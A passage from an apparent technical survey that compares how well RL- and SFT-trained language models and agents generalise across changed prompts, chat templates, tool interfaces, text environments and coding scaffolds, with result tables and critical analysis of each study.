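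When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT, every run failed because the model produced long, unstructured replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer. RL also failed to correct a model that had been through too much SFT. That model kept applying the training rule to the face cards even when the prompt defined them differently. A developer who fine-tunes a model heavily in one scaffold before starting RL may face a similar problem.

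### Varied prompts change the result

Lin and colleagues argue that SFT fails in such tests because the training instructions never change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban prompt named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" during training, but used numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols for them at test. After SFT on correct moves alone, both models solved more than 90% of the puzzles with the original words and none with the new names.

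To find out why, the researchers built a "fake" environment. Its prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but the program behind it accepted only the original words, so a model could succeed only by ignoring that instruction. The SFT models solved at least 90% of these puzzles, which showed that they could still play Sokoban but were no longer using the line that named the moves.

The fix was to replace the names of the moves with random words in each training example and define those words in the prompt. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. "With reasoning" means the training examples included worked reasoning before the answer.

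| Training | Original words | Numbers | Letters | Symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 92% | 84% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 73% | 22% | 3% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 76% | 55% | 0% |

RL clearly did better than answer-only SFT, but the model's score still depended on the names. The RL model scored 35 points lower with arbitrary symbols than with the original words. Llama did worse after RL, solving 43% of puzzles with the original words and 10% to 28% with the new names. Without the starting models' scores under each set of names, we can't tell how much of these gaps came from training. The brief SFT before RL, which both models needed to earn any reward, may also have contributed.

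The RL-trained models lost much less accuracy in the card game. Qwen's success rate fell from 93% under the training rule to between 80% and 87% when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and Llama's fell from 92% to between 83% and 87%. Robustness can therefore vary by task even with the same algorithm and the same two models.

These experiments show that varied prompts can matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. They don't show that the two methods generalise equally well from the same data, because all the RL runs used fixed prompts. A fairer comparison is between RL and SFT with reasoning, both trained with fixed names. When the words changed, RL kept a larger share of its original score than SFT did in five of the six comparisons across the two models, though the difference was often small. The successful SFT data also depended partly on RL, because the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B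 model that had first been trained by RL on each task.

To test whether RL's advantage comes from staying close to the starting model, Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from that model. The penalty helped with renamed moves, but less than varied prompts did. Their RL runs had no such penalty. Keeping changes to the model small may therefore protect some of its ability to read instructions, but it does not replace training data in which the instructions matter.

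The disagreement also reflects differences in experimental design. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT (2026)* points out that Chu and colleagues trained the SFT model without long worked reasoning, and that Huan and colleagues trained for a relatively short time. It also distinguishes keeping old abilities from gaining new ones that generalise, which many comparisons of SFT and RL conflate.

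### From mathematics to other subjects

Researchers also debate whether RL training on one subject improves performance on others. Experiments that train a model on mathematics and evaluate it on law or medicine test whether RL reliably teaches general skills. They don't isolate the effect of surface form, because law and medicine also require different knowledge.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on mathematics problems. RL raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.9 and its average on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem helped about as much on the mathematics tests but less on the other tests.

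However, RL had more data, because it generated eight solutions to each problem. Hou and colleagues therefore gave SFT more solutions too. SFT nearly matched RL on the other tests when it had as many correct solutions as the model had found during RL, about 39,000. Adding some 98,000 incorrect solutions closed the remaining gap, perhaps because many of them contained useful intermediate steps. SFT surpassed RL when 90% of the solutions came from the RL-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B. As in the Sokoban study, the best SFT data came largely from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that a developer could skip RL.

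Some of the apparent transfer to other subjects is probably a change in answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. Most of the questions have ten options, so guessing would yield about 10%. The 1.1% score suggests that the grader couldn't find a valid answer in most replies. Training on mathematics can hardly have taught the model enough about other subjects to explain the 36-point rise after RL. Hou and colleagues don't separate format failures from wrong answers in these scores.

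*Breaking Barriers*, by Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion about RL. They compared 18 open-weight models trained by RL, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families, with the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the subjects used for training and fell by 3.2 points in others. Results varied widely between models. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, trained on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other subjects. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.1 points in coding and lost 23.3 in other subjects.

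Because those 18 models differed in many ways besides their subjects, Hu and colleagues also used RL to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-based subjects such as law and medicine. Gains in mathematics and programming carried over from one to the other, but not to the knowledge-based subjects. This is evidence against the claim that RL generalises whatever the task, but it doesn't show that SFT would have done better, because the study didn't include SFT.

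The two studies may disagree partly because of their starting models. Qwen2.5-7B had not been through instruction tuning, so RL could raise its scores in every subject by teaching it to give a readable answer. Hu and colleagues mostly chose models that could already follow basic instructions before RL, which left less to gain this way.

### Chat templates and habits from before RL

A chat template is fixed text that software puts around a user's question, for instance to mark where the question ends or to request a certain answer format. It is like a very small scaffold. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Liu and colleagues who studied tool schemas, tested how much templates affect base models before any RL. The table gives the average score of two Qwen2.5-Math models on five mathematics benchmarks.

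| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Template from DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model scored zero with the R1-Zero template, which requires reasoning and an answer in separate tags, but 38.2% when it received only the question. If a developer began RL with this template and the score rose from 0% to 38%, the rise would look like a large gain in mathematical skill, even though the model could have reached the same score from the question alone, without training. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which RL then reconstructs.

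One suspected reason Qwen2.5-Math does best without a template is that its developers included questions joined directly to their answers in the original training text. The Llama and DeepSeek base models tested alongside it answered more questions with a suitable template than without one. *SimpleRL-Zoo (2025)* also warns against generalising from Qwen2.5, whose base models already follow instructions and reflect on their answers before RL. It therefore includes Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models as well.

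Developers can also mistake RL for the source of a habit that it only made more frequent. They had treated passages where a model questions its own work as a sign that RL produces new reasoning skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues found such passages in nearly all the base models they examined, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

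The length of a model's replies may change for reasons unrelated to skill. A common version of group-based RL divides each reply's score by its length in tokens and applies the result to every token. If two wrong replies both score −0.5, a 1,000-token reply is penalised by 0.0005 per token, and a 4,000-token reply by only a quarter of that. Training therefore discourages long wrong replies less than short ones, and wrong replies can grow longer over time. Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division and found that this stopped the growth without reducing accuracy. Longer replies could lower an agent's score in a scaffold that caps reply length.

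Despite these findings, RL may still teach more than format. Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL with Qwen's own template, and the trained model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, well above the base model's score with any of the four prompts. To measure what RL added, researchers should compare the trained model with the starting model under both its best prompt and the training template.

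### Code that looks different but does the same thing

A coding agent can also depend on the form of the repository it works on. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote code from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro in ways that shouldn't change what it does. Their 14 rewrites include swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming local variables, splitting a string into parts and adding code that never runs. When they applied each rewrite throughout three projects with more than 42,000 tests in total, every test gave the same result as before.

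The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On each of 54 tasks, every agent made 20 attempts with the original code and one attempt with each of 20 rewritten versions. A typical rewrite targeted about 7% of the lines. The repeated runs on the original code let the researchers separate the effect of the rewrites from ordinary variation between runs.

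The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-Bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop, and the average drop on the other 23 was roughly 2.5 points. The significance tests treat the chosen tasks as fixed, so they don't show how large the effect would be across either full benchmark.

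The scaffold influenced which models were sensitive to the rewrites. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. Averaged over the four models, the loss was smaller in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode on both benchmarks. The cost of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified rose by between 4% and 23% in all eight combinations of model and scaffold.

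The experiment tested only finished models, so it can't show that RL taught them to recognise familiar code instead of understanding it. Their dependence on surface form could come from pretraining, SFT or RL, or from memory of the original repositories. The rewrites also aren't all purely superficial. Some insert unused code containing a keyword from the issue, so a search returns false leads, which misled Opus on one task. Even a programmer who understood the code perfectly might need longer to find the right file.

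Other failures fit the idea of a misleading surface cue more closely. In one, Kimi blamed a failing test on a string that the researchers had harmlessly split in two, and submitted a wrong repair. Unusual-looking code may not fully explain such failures, though. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis (2026)* based its rewrites on patterns in existing repositories, which models have presumably seen often, and still found agents surprisingly susceptible to them when searching for security flaws.

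Running a model on the original and rewritten tasks before and after RL, in the same scaffold, would show whether RL was responsible. Rewrites that insert false leads should be analysed separately, because an agent that learned to search more widely during RL would also come across more false leads.

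## Do agents trained by RL in text environments cope with new prompts and interfaces?

Agents trained by RL in text environments can keep most of their gains when only the wording or layout of the prompt changes, but they keep very little in a different environment. A text environment is a simulated world, such as a house or an online shop, that uses text to describe each situation and receive commands.

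Moving an agent to another environment can change the prompt, the interface and the task. A new prompt may present the same situation differently. A new interface may offer other actions, require another syntax or return other feedback. A new task may call for different knowledge or a different strategy. A drop in performance when only the prompt changes is the clearest sign that the agent has overfitted to the form of its training prompts, but most studies that move agents between environments change all three at once.

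### The same task in a different prompt

Aissi and colleagues ran an early direct test of whether RL ties an agent to its prompt, using two environments. In BabyAI-Text, which mainly requires exploration, the agent moves around a small grid with six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and receives observations such as "You see a grey key 2 steps right". In TWC-Medium, which mainly requires common sense, it tidies a room by choosing from a list of plausible actions.

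The agents didn't write their actions freely. For each possible action a, the researchers calculated the probability P(a | p) that the model would write it after prompt p. The policy was

π(a | p) = P(a | p)^(1/|a|) / Σ_b P(b | p)^(1/|b|),

where |a| is the number of tokens in a and the sum runs over all possible actions b. The exponent keeps long actions from losing merely because they are long. A two-token action whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.5, not 0.25. Since the agent could choose only from the possible actions, no parser could reject its output. Any loss under a new prompt was therefore a worse decision and not a formatting failure.

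Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. It ran for 500,000 steps with each of five random seeds. Some models trained only on the plain formulation, which gives each kind of information its own line. Others trained on all four formulations: the plain one and the reordered, tagged and prose versions.

After training on the plain formulation, the 78-million- and 780-million-parameter versions of Flan-T5 solved more than 90% of the household tasks with that formulation, up from at most 45%. In the worst cases, success fell by over 30 points when the researchers switched to prose in the household environment or to tags in the grid world. Missing information can't explain the drop with prose, because the prose version also tells the agent that things are out of place and need putting away.

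Two larger models, tested only in the household environment, lost less but showed the same pattern.

| Model after RL on the plain formulation | Plain | Reordered | Tagged | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Flan-T5 2.7B | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |

The most harmful change was different for each model. Llama lost most from a new order, which hardly affected Flan-T5.

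The results also show that RL made the 780-million-parameter model overfit to its prompt formulation. Before training, it solved about 38% of the household tasks, with no significant difference between formulations. After training on the plain formulation, the differences were significant, but the model's average over all four formulations had risen to 83%. If it solved between 90% and 100% of the tasks with the plain formulation, it must have averaged 77% to 81% with the other three, which means that roughly 63% to 82% of its improvement with the plain formulation carried over to them.

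### Making formats look alike inside the model

To look for a cause, Aissi and colleagues compared the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers that encode a prompt inside the network. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was about 0.99 between different situations in the same format, but much lower when the same situation was presented in two formats, as the table shows for the household environment.

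| Model | Before RL | After RL on one format | After RL on four formats | After RL on one format with a contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The paper presents this clustering by format as evidence of prompt overfitting. But the clustering was just as strong before training, so RL can't have added it. It also doesn't always lead to uneven results, since models trained on all four formats clustered prompts as strongly as before but performed about equally well with each in the household environment. A similarity of 0.99 between two situations doesn't mean that the model confuses them either, because if it did, it could not have solved over 90% of the tasks.

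The contrastive loss in the last column is an extra training objective that pulls together the representations of one situation in two formats. For each comparison, the loss is

max(D_same − D_other + 1, 0).

D_same is the squared distance between the representations of one situation in two formats, and D_other is the squared distance between the representations of two different situations. If D_same is 4 and D_other is 1, the loss is 4. The loss is zero only when D_same is smaller than D_other by at least 1. The researchers added the average of this loss, weighted by 0.5, to the PPO loss. The agent still acted only on plain prompts, but the added loss used all four formats.

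They then tested the models on the fifth formulation, which neither kind of training had included.

| Model | RL on four formats | RL on one format with the contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 77% | 92% |
| Flan-T5 780M | 80% | 86% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 66% | 76% |

The 780-million-parameter model improved by about as much as the reported spread in its results, but all three models improved. The baseline was RL on four formats, so the comparison doesn't show how much the loss adds to ordinary training on one format. In the grid world, the loss had no clear advantage over training on four formats. The 780-million-parameter model averaged 82% with the loss and 85% with the four formats.

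The contrastive loss also improved answers to questions about the household environment. Accuracy at counting objects in a described scene was 9% before RL, 13% after RL on one format, 25% after RL on four formats and 52% with the contrastive loss. RL on a single format had evidently taught the model to act well, but little that it could use in another kind of prompt.

All these models are small and old by current standards, and the newest, Llama 7B, dates from 2023. Later models have been trained far more to follow instructions, so they may depend less on layout. The farm experiments with Qwen3-4B are consistent with this, because the trained agent coped with renamed and anonymised fields. But changing the labels in a prompt is a milder test than rewriting the whole prompt as prose.

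### New tool names and action menus

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct handles changes to its tools. They built an artificial environment with map queries and calculations, then trained one copy of the model by SFT and another by RL, using similar amounts of compute. Both copies achieved near-perfect success when nothing changed. The 6,050 training examples included none of the types of change being studied, and the researchers then tested the agents on 880 other examples.

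Several of the tests change only names. One renames the field that holds a tool's arguments from `arguments` to `args` or `parameters`. Others add a meaningless suffix to a tool's name, or replace the name with a synonym or a random label such as `Tool_2A3D`. The description still explains what the tool does, so an agent that relies on it has the information it needs. In another test, a familiar tool keeps its name but its new description forbids using it, so an agent that calls it anyway is following the name rather than the description.

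Other tests change what the agent has to do. A tool that used to multiply by 0.5 may now multiply by 0.1, or two tools may have to run in the opposite order. Across the full range of tests, both agents got worse, but in different ways. The SFT agent tended to rely on memorised names and call sequences. The RL agent made better use of the tools' meaning but was poor at recognising when a task had no solution. Lv and colleagues attribute this weakness to the reward, which encourages an agent to keep pursuing an answer, so it has little to do with surface form. The contrast between the agents agrees with the card-game and navigation results in the previous section, where RL also coped better than SFT with changed rules.

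A change in the available actions can be harder to handle than a change in their names. In the farm simulations, Gui and colleagues trained two groups of agents on different action menus and tested both on a new menu with only nitrogen and water. The first group had trained on a menu that included both, while the second had trained with them only in separate menus. On the scale where following the fixed agronomic rules earns 1, the first group scored 0.29 higher than the model before RL, and the second scored 0.44 lower.

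The second group had practised with both inputs, so familiarity with each action was apparently not enough. It may never have learned to weigh one against the other. But the software that converted actions into crop growth also differed between the menus, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the menu.

### The same interface with new tasks

When the interface stays fixed and only the task changes, RL gains often carry over. Xi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, a form of the group-based RL described earlier, in five environments:

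- WebShop is an online shop in which the agent searches for a product and clicks through to it.
- SearchQA asks factual questions and provides a search engine.
- TextCraft requires the agent to craft items as in the game Minecraft.
- ALFWorld sets household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away.
- BabyAI is a grid world like the one that Aissi and colleagues used, but with more commands.

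Before comparing environments, the researchers split each environment's tasks into easy and hard groups and trained separate models on each group. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks. The last column shows how much of the gain from training on hard tasks also appeared when the model trained only on easy ones.

| Environment | Before RL | RL on easy tasks | RL on hard tasks | Share of the gain |
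|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

The agents did more than memorise solutions to the easy tasks, but some of what they carried over may be habits tied to the environment's commands and feedback, which were the same in both groups.

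In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a larger change, a change of subject. They used RL to teach models to solve mathematics problems with a code interpreter, which runs Python programs and returns their output, and then tested the models on three broader reasoning benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy.

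| Setup | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, no RL | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| Tool, no RL | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Tool, after RL on mathematics | 53.2% | 62.0% |

Without RL, access to the interpreter lowered accuracy. After RL on mathematics alone, the models did better with the interpreter than the untrained models did without it. This is good evidence that practice with a tool can help in subjects outside the training set. The benefit was uneven, though, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the trained 7B model with the interpreter scored only 3.2 points higher than the untrained one without it.

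Some of the improvement also came from learning the tool-call format. When training began from a base model, format accuracy rose from 0.3 to 1.0. The comparison isn't strictly before and after, because the main RL runs started from base models, while the paper describes its untrained comparison models as instruction-tuned.

Chen and colleagues credit the transfer partly to three design choices: a standard way to submit answers, a reward for correct format and a prompt template with tags for reasoning and tool calls. Removing any one of them lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 9 to 13 points on WebInstruct, the multi-subject benchmark, but also by 10 to 13 points on competition mathematics. The choices therefore seem to have improved training in general rather than transfer in particular. The tool and the template were the same in training and testing, so the study did not test whether these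 models could use an interpreter through another scaffold.

Gui and colleagues obtained a similar result by changing the objective. In all three training runs, agents that reasoned before acting and had trained only to maximise crop yield also outperformed the untrained model when the prompt asked for profit, careful use of water or careful use of nutrients. Training on several objectives improved the scores on those three by a further 0.55 to 0.67, a modest gain on totals of about 4 to 6. A healthy crop contributes to all of these objectives, so an agent didn't need an entirely new strategy for each.

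### New environments

Most of the gain from RL disappeared when Xi and colleagues tested their agents in other environments. Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment where an agent was trained. In the other four, they rose by an average of 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, or about 7% and 8% of the average gain in the training environment. The first row of the table gives the 7B model's scores before RL, and the other rows give the change in points after training in each environment.

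| | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before RL | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Change after WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| Change after SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Change after TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Change after ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| Change after BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

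Training in one environment raised the score in an unseen one in 15 of the 20 pairings. The losses were mostly small, but training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25, and training in SearchQA cut the ALFWorld score by almost 10 points.

ALFWorld and WebShop have different commands, but they also require different skills, since shopping is unlike heating an apple and putting it away. An agent that didn't depend on its interface at all might still gain little in WebShop from practice in ALFWorld, so these figures can't be used to measure overfitting to the interface.

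The largest positive transfer occurred between two environments that both require search. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score by 18 points, even though the two environments have different prompts and available actions. In an example from the paper, the untrained agent pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and found the right item.

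Poor feedback can also limit transfer. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, without indicating what was wrong. Xi and colleagues suggest that this, together with strict command checking, explains why training in other environments helped so little there. An agent with a useful plan may still fail because it can't work out which commands ALFWorld accepts.

Skills transferred even less between the three farm simulators. Gui and colleagues found that, for agents that reasoned before acting, training in one simulator lowered the score in another in four of six cases. In the other two cases, the agents were tested in DSSAT, where the untrained model had scored zero because of format errors. The agents trained elsewhere scored 0.31 and 0.45 there, at least partly because they had learned to write valid answers. The simulators differ in their crop dynamics, which the prompt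 never describes, as well as in their fields, units and action menus.

### Did BabyAI's list of valid actions cause the damage?

Xi and colleagues attribute the 7B model's poor WebShop score to BabyAI's interface, which is the only one among the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. They argue that the agent came to depend on this list and could no longer find valid actions without it. If so, RL made the agent rely on a convenient cue, much like the tool's position in the earlier example.

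The researchers didn't test this explanation, and some of their data fit it poorly. The same training almost doubled the 3B model's WebShop score, from 15.30 to 28.36. When they trained a 7B model first in WebShop and then in BabyAI, its WebShop score barely changed (86.50 to 86.38), though a general inability to act without a list should have hurt that model too. The damage still seems real, because adding BabyAI as a second stage lowered the WebShop scores of 7B models first trained in TextCraft, ALFWorld or SearchQA, with the largest drop from 38.30 to 23.00.

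A Stanford student project tested the explanation by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in BabyAI twice with the same algorithm and data, changing only the list of actions. One version received the full list of valid actions at every turn, while the other received only a few fixed examples of the action format. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Model | BabyAI with the list | BabyAI without the list | ALFWorld |
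|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 27.3 | 18.8 | 1.3 |
| RL with the list | 32.1 | 27.3 | 1.3 |
| RL with examples only | 32.3 | 28.1 | 1.3 |

When the list was removed, the untrained model's score fell by 8.5 points, but the score of the model trained with the list fell by only 4.8, so training had apparently reduced the dependence on it. Adding a similar list to the ALFWorld prompts didn't help either trained model.

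The project suggests that the agent had learned to head for the nearest plausible object and act on it, a strategy suited to BabyAI. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to heat an apple. It looked in the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and then repeated commands that had no effect. If that explanation is right, the agent failed to handle a new task rather than overfitting to the interface.

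The experiment is too limited to settle the matter. RL raised the BabyAI score by only 5 points, compared with 25 for the 3B model in the original study, so there may have been too little training for a dependence to form. The ALFWorld score corresponds to one success in 80 games, so it could hardly fall. The project trained each version only once and tested it on just 50 BabyAI games. Above all, it didn't test WebShop or the 7B model, where the unexplained drop occurred. Training the 7B model with and without the list and testing both copies in WebShop would be a much stronger test.

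### Training in several environments

An agent can learn a second environment without losing much of its skill in the first. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in all 20 ordered pairs of their environments. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 86.32 in WebShop and 82.50 in TextCraft, about the same as models trained in each alone. But a model trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.59 in BabyAI, 13 points below a model trained only in BabyAI, and also lost 6 points in ALFWorld.

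The researchers also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture. The two methods gave similar final results, close to those of separate training in most environments, so one set of weights can handle five interfaces. Because training used all five environments, none was left to test whether these models could cope with an unseen one.

Each of the 20 pairs leaves three environments unseen. Averaged over all the pairs, the gain in these unseen environments works out at 3.8 points, barely more than the 3.4 after training in one environment. These scores don't support Xi and colleagues' conclusion that training in several environments substantially improves generalisation. The order of training made a large difference. A model trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.63 in TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.00, well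 below the untrained model.

Two environments may be too few, or too different from each other, for an agent to learn what they have in common. Gui and colleagues trained one agent on more closely related tasks, using many combinations of simulator, action menu and objective, and held out four other combinations of the same components. On one of the four, making a profit in the DSSAT simulator, the agent achieved 86% of the gain of a specialist trained on that combination, although some of this gain again came from learning the output format. The agent also improved on the untrained model when managing nutrients in the WOFOST simulator. On the other two, making a profit in WOFOST and in Cycles, it scored slightly below the untrained model, even though it had trained on every simulator, menu and objective involved in other combinations.

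## Do coding agents trained in one scaffold work in another?

Coding agents trained in one scaffold usually still beat their starting models in another, but the share of the gain that carries over varies widely. In the most direct study, which concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained agents sometimes improved more in the new scaffold than in the one used for training, and sometimes did worse than their starting models. Leading commercial models do better in their developers' own scaffolds in some comparisons but not in others. Outsiders can test these models only after training, so the comparisons can't show whether training is the reason.

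### Four fine-tuned models in four scaffolds

Thangarajah and colleagues tested four open models of about 30 billion parameters on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with at most 100 turns per task. Other teams had fine-tuned the four from two base models, which Thangarajah and colleagues also tested. One of the four, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, is the fine-tuned model in the opening section's example. The table gives pass@1 in percent. Asterisks mark published results, and Thangarajah and colleagues ran the rest.

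| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6* | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2* | 26.4 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5* | 15.6 | 50.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (base) | 25.2* | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7* | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |

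SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained by SFT on trajectories collected in OpenHands, so their results are not direct evidence about RL. SERA and Nex-N1 came from other training pipelines. Thangarajah and colleagues say both were fine-tuned, Nex-N1 on trajectories in many formats, but they don't say whether either also went through RL.

Every fine-tuned model scores much lower in at least one other scaffold than in OpenHands. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models still beat their base models in 11 of 12 tests. The next table gives the change in score from the base model, in points. For the two models trained in OpenHands, it also gives the retained gain, which is the share of the OpenHands improvement that appears in the other scaffold.

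| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | +23.6 | +29.6 (125%) | +21.0 (89%) | −10.0 (−42%) |
| Nebius | +24.5 | +6.4 (26%) | +19.2 (78%) | +8.2 (33%) |
| SERA | +25.2 | +18.4 | +10.2 | +17.4 |
| Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +7.6 | +27.6 | +7.8 |

SWE-Lego and Nebius both trained on OpenHands trajectories, but SWE-Lego's gain was larger in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands, while Nebius kept only a quarter of its gain. The training scaffold alone therefore doesn't determine how well an agent performs in another scaffold. The two models differ in base model, training data and method. For example, SWE-Lego masked errors in the trajectories and used a curriculum, but no experiment shows whether either choice helped in mini-swe-agent.

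Nex-N1 did slightly better in Claude Code than in OpenHands but gained less than 8 points in each of the other two scaffolds. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that mixing scaffolds in the training data is not enough to remove the dependence. Results from a single model can't establish that, because there is no copy of Nex-N1 trained on the same amount of data from one scaffold, and such a copy might have done worse.

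### Did fine-tuning cause the gap?

Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning creates the differences between scaffolds, but their claim that models don't show these differences before fine-tuning is too strong. Qwen3-32B already scored 21 points lower in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands before SWE-Lego's fine-tuning, which narrowed the gap to 15 points (see the opening section).

They claim more carefully that each base model's scores span a smaller range than any fine-tuned model's. This is true in points, with ranges of 21.0 and 13.6 for the base models and 27.8 to 44.2 for the fine-tuned ones. But SWE-Lego's range, the widest, depends on its score in OpenCode, whose parser couldn't read most of the model's tool calls. Across the other three scaffolds, its range is 15.0 points, compared with 21.0 for its base model.

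The result also depends on the measure, as the SERA example showed. Nex-N1's scores span more points than its base model's, but its worst score is 31% of its best, compared with 28% for the base model.

Nebius provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can make a model depend on its scaffold. Its base model scored almost equally in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, so an existing weakness can't explain why the fine-tuned model scored 14 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands. The gains are also uneven when measured in odds instead of points. Fine-tuning multiplied the model's odds of solving a task by 2.9 in OpenHands and 2.3 in Claude Code, but only by about 1.5 in OpenCode and 1.6 in mini-swe-agent.

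Nebius gained 16 points less in OpenCode than in OpenHands and 18 points less in mini-swe-agent. Chance is unlikely to explain either shortfall, because the standard error is only about 4 points even if the four scores in each comparison are treated as independent. Chance could explain Nebius's 5-point shortfall in Claude Code and SWE-Lego's shortfall of less than 3 points there.

The OpenHands figures for Nebius and its base model are both published results, and differences in settings could have affected them. If those differences had added 5 points to the apparent gain in OpenHands, the share of the gain retained would be 42% in OpenCode and 33% in mini-swe-agent, still less than half.

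There may also have been less room for improvement in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. This is less likely given that SERA gained 17 points in OpenCode and SWE-Lego gained 30 in mini-swe-agent, but both started from a different base model than Nebius's model did. Fine-tuning a second copy of Nebius's base model on OpenCode trajectories would show how much that base model could have gained there.

Other teams have also found that skills learned in one scaffold carry over unevenly to others. Thangarajah and colleagues cite the Qwen3-Coder-Next technical report, in which models trained in OpenHands did poorly in SWE-agent, while models trained in SWE-agent did moderately well in OpenHands. They also cite SWE-Gym, where the same training data produced different results in OpenHands and MoatlessTools, another scaffold.

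### Do planning conventions explain the loss?

Thangarajah and colleagues think models lose performance in a new scaffold mainly because agents plan differently in different scaffolds. They distinguish explicit planning, where the agent writes a plan before changing any code, from implicit planning. Implicit planning covers how the agent divides up the work, when it stops exploring, how it orders its tool calls and how it reacts to failure. Fine-tuning in OpenHands would teach a model that scaffold's mixture of the two, which might not suit another scaffold.

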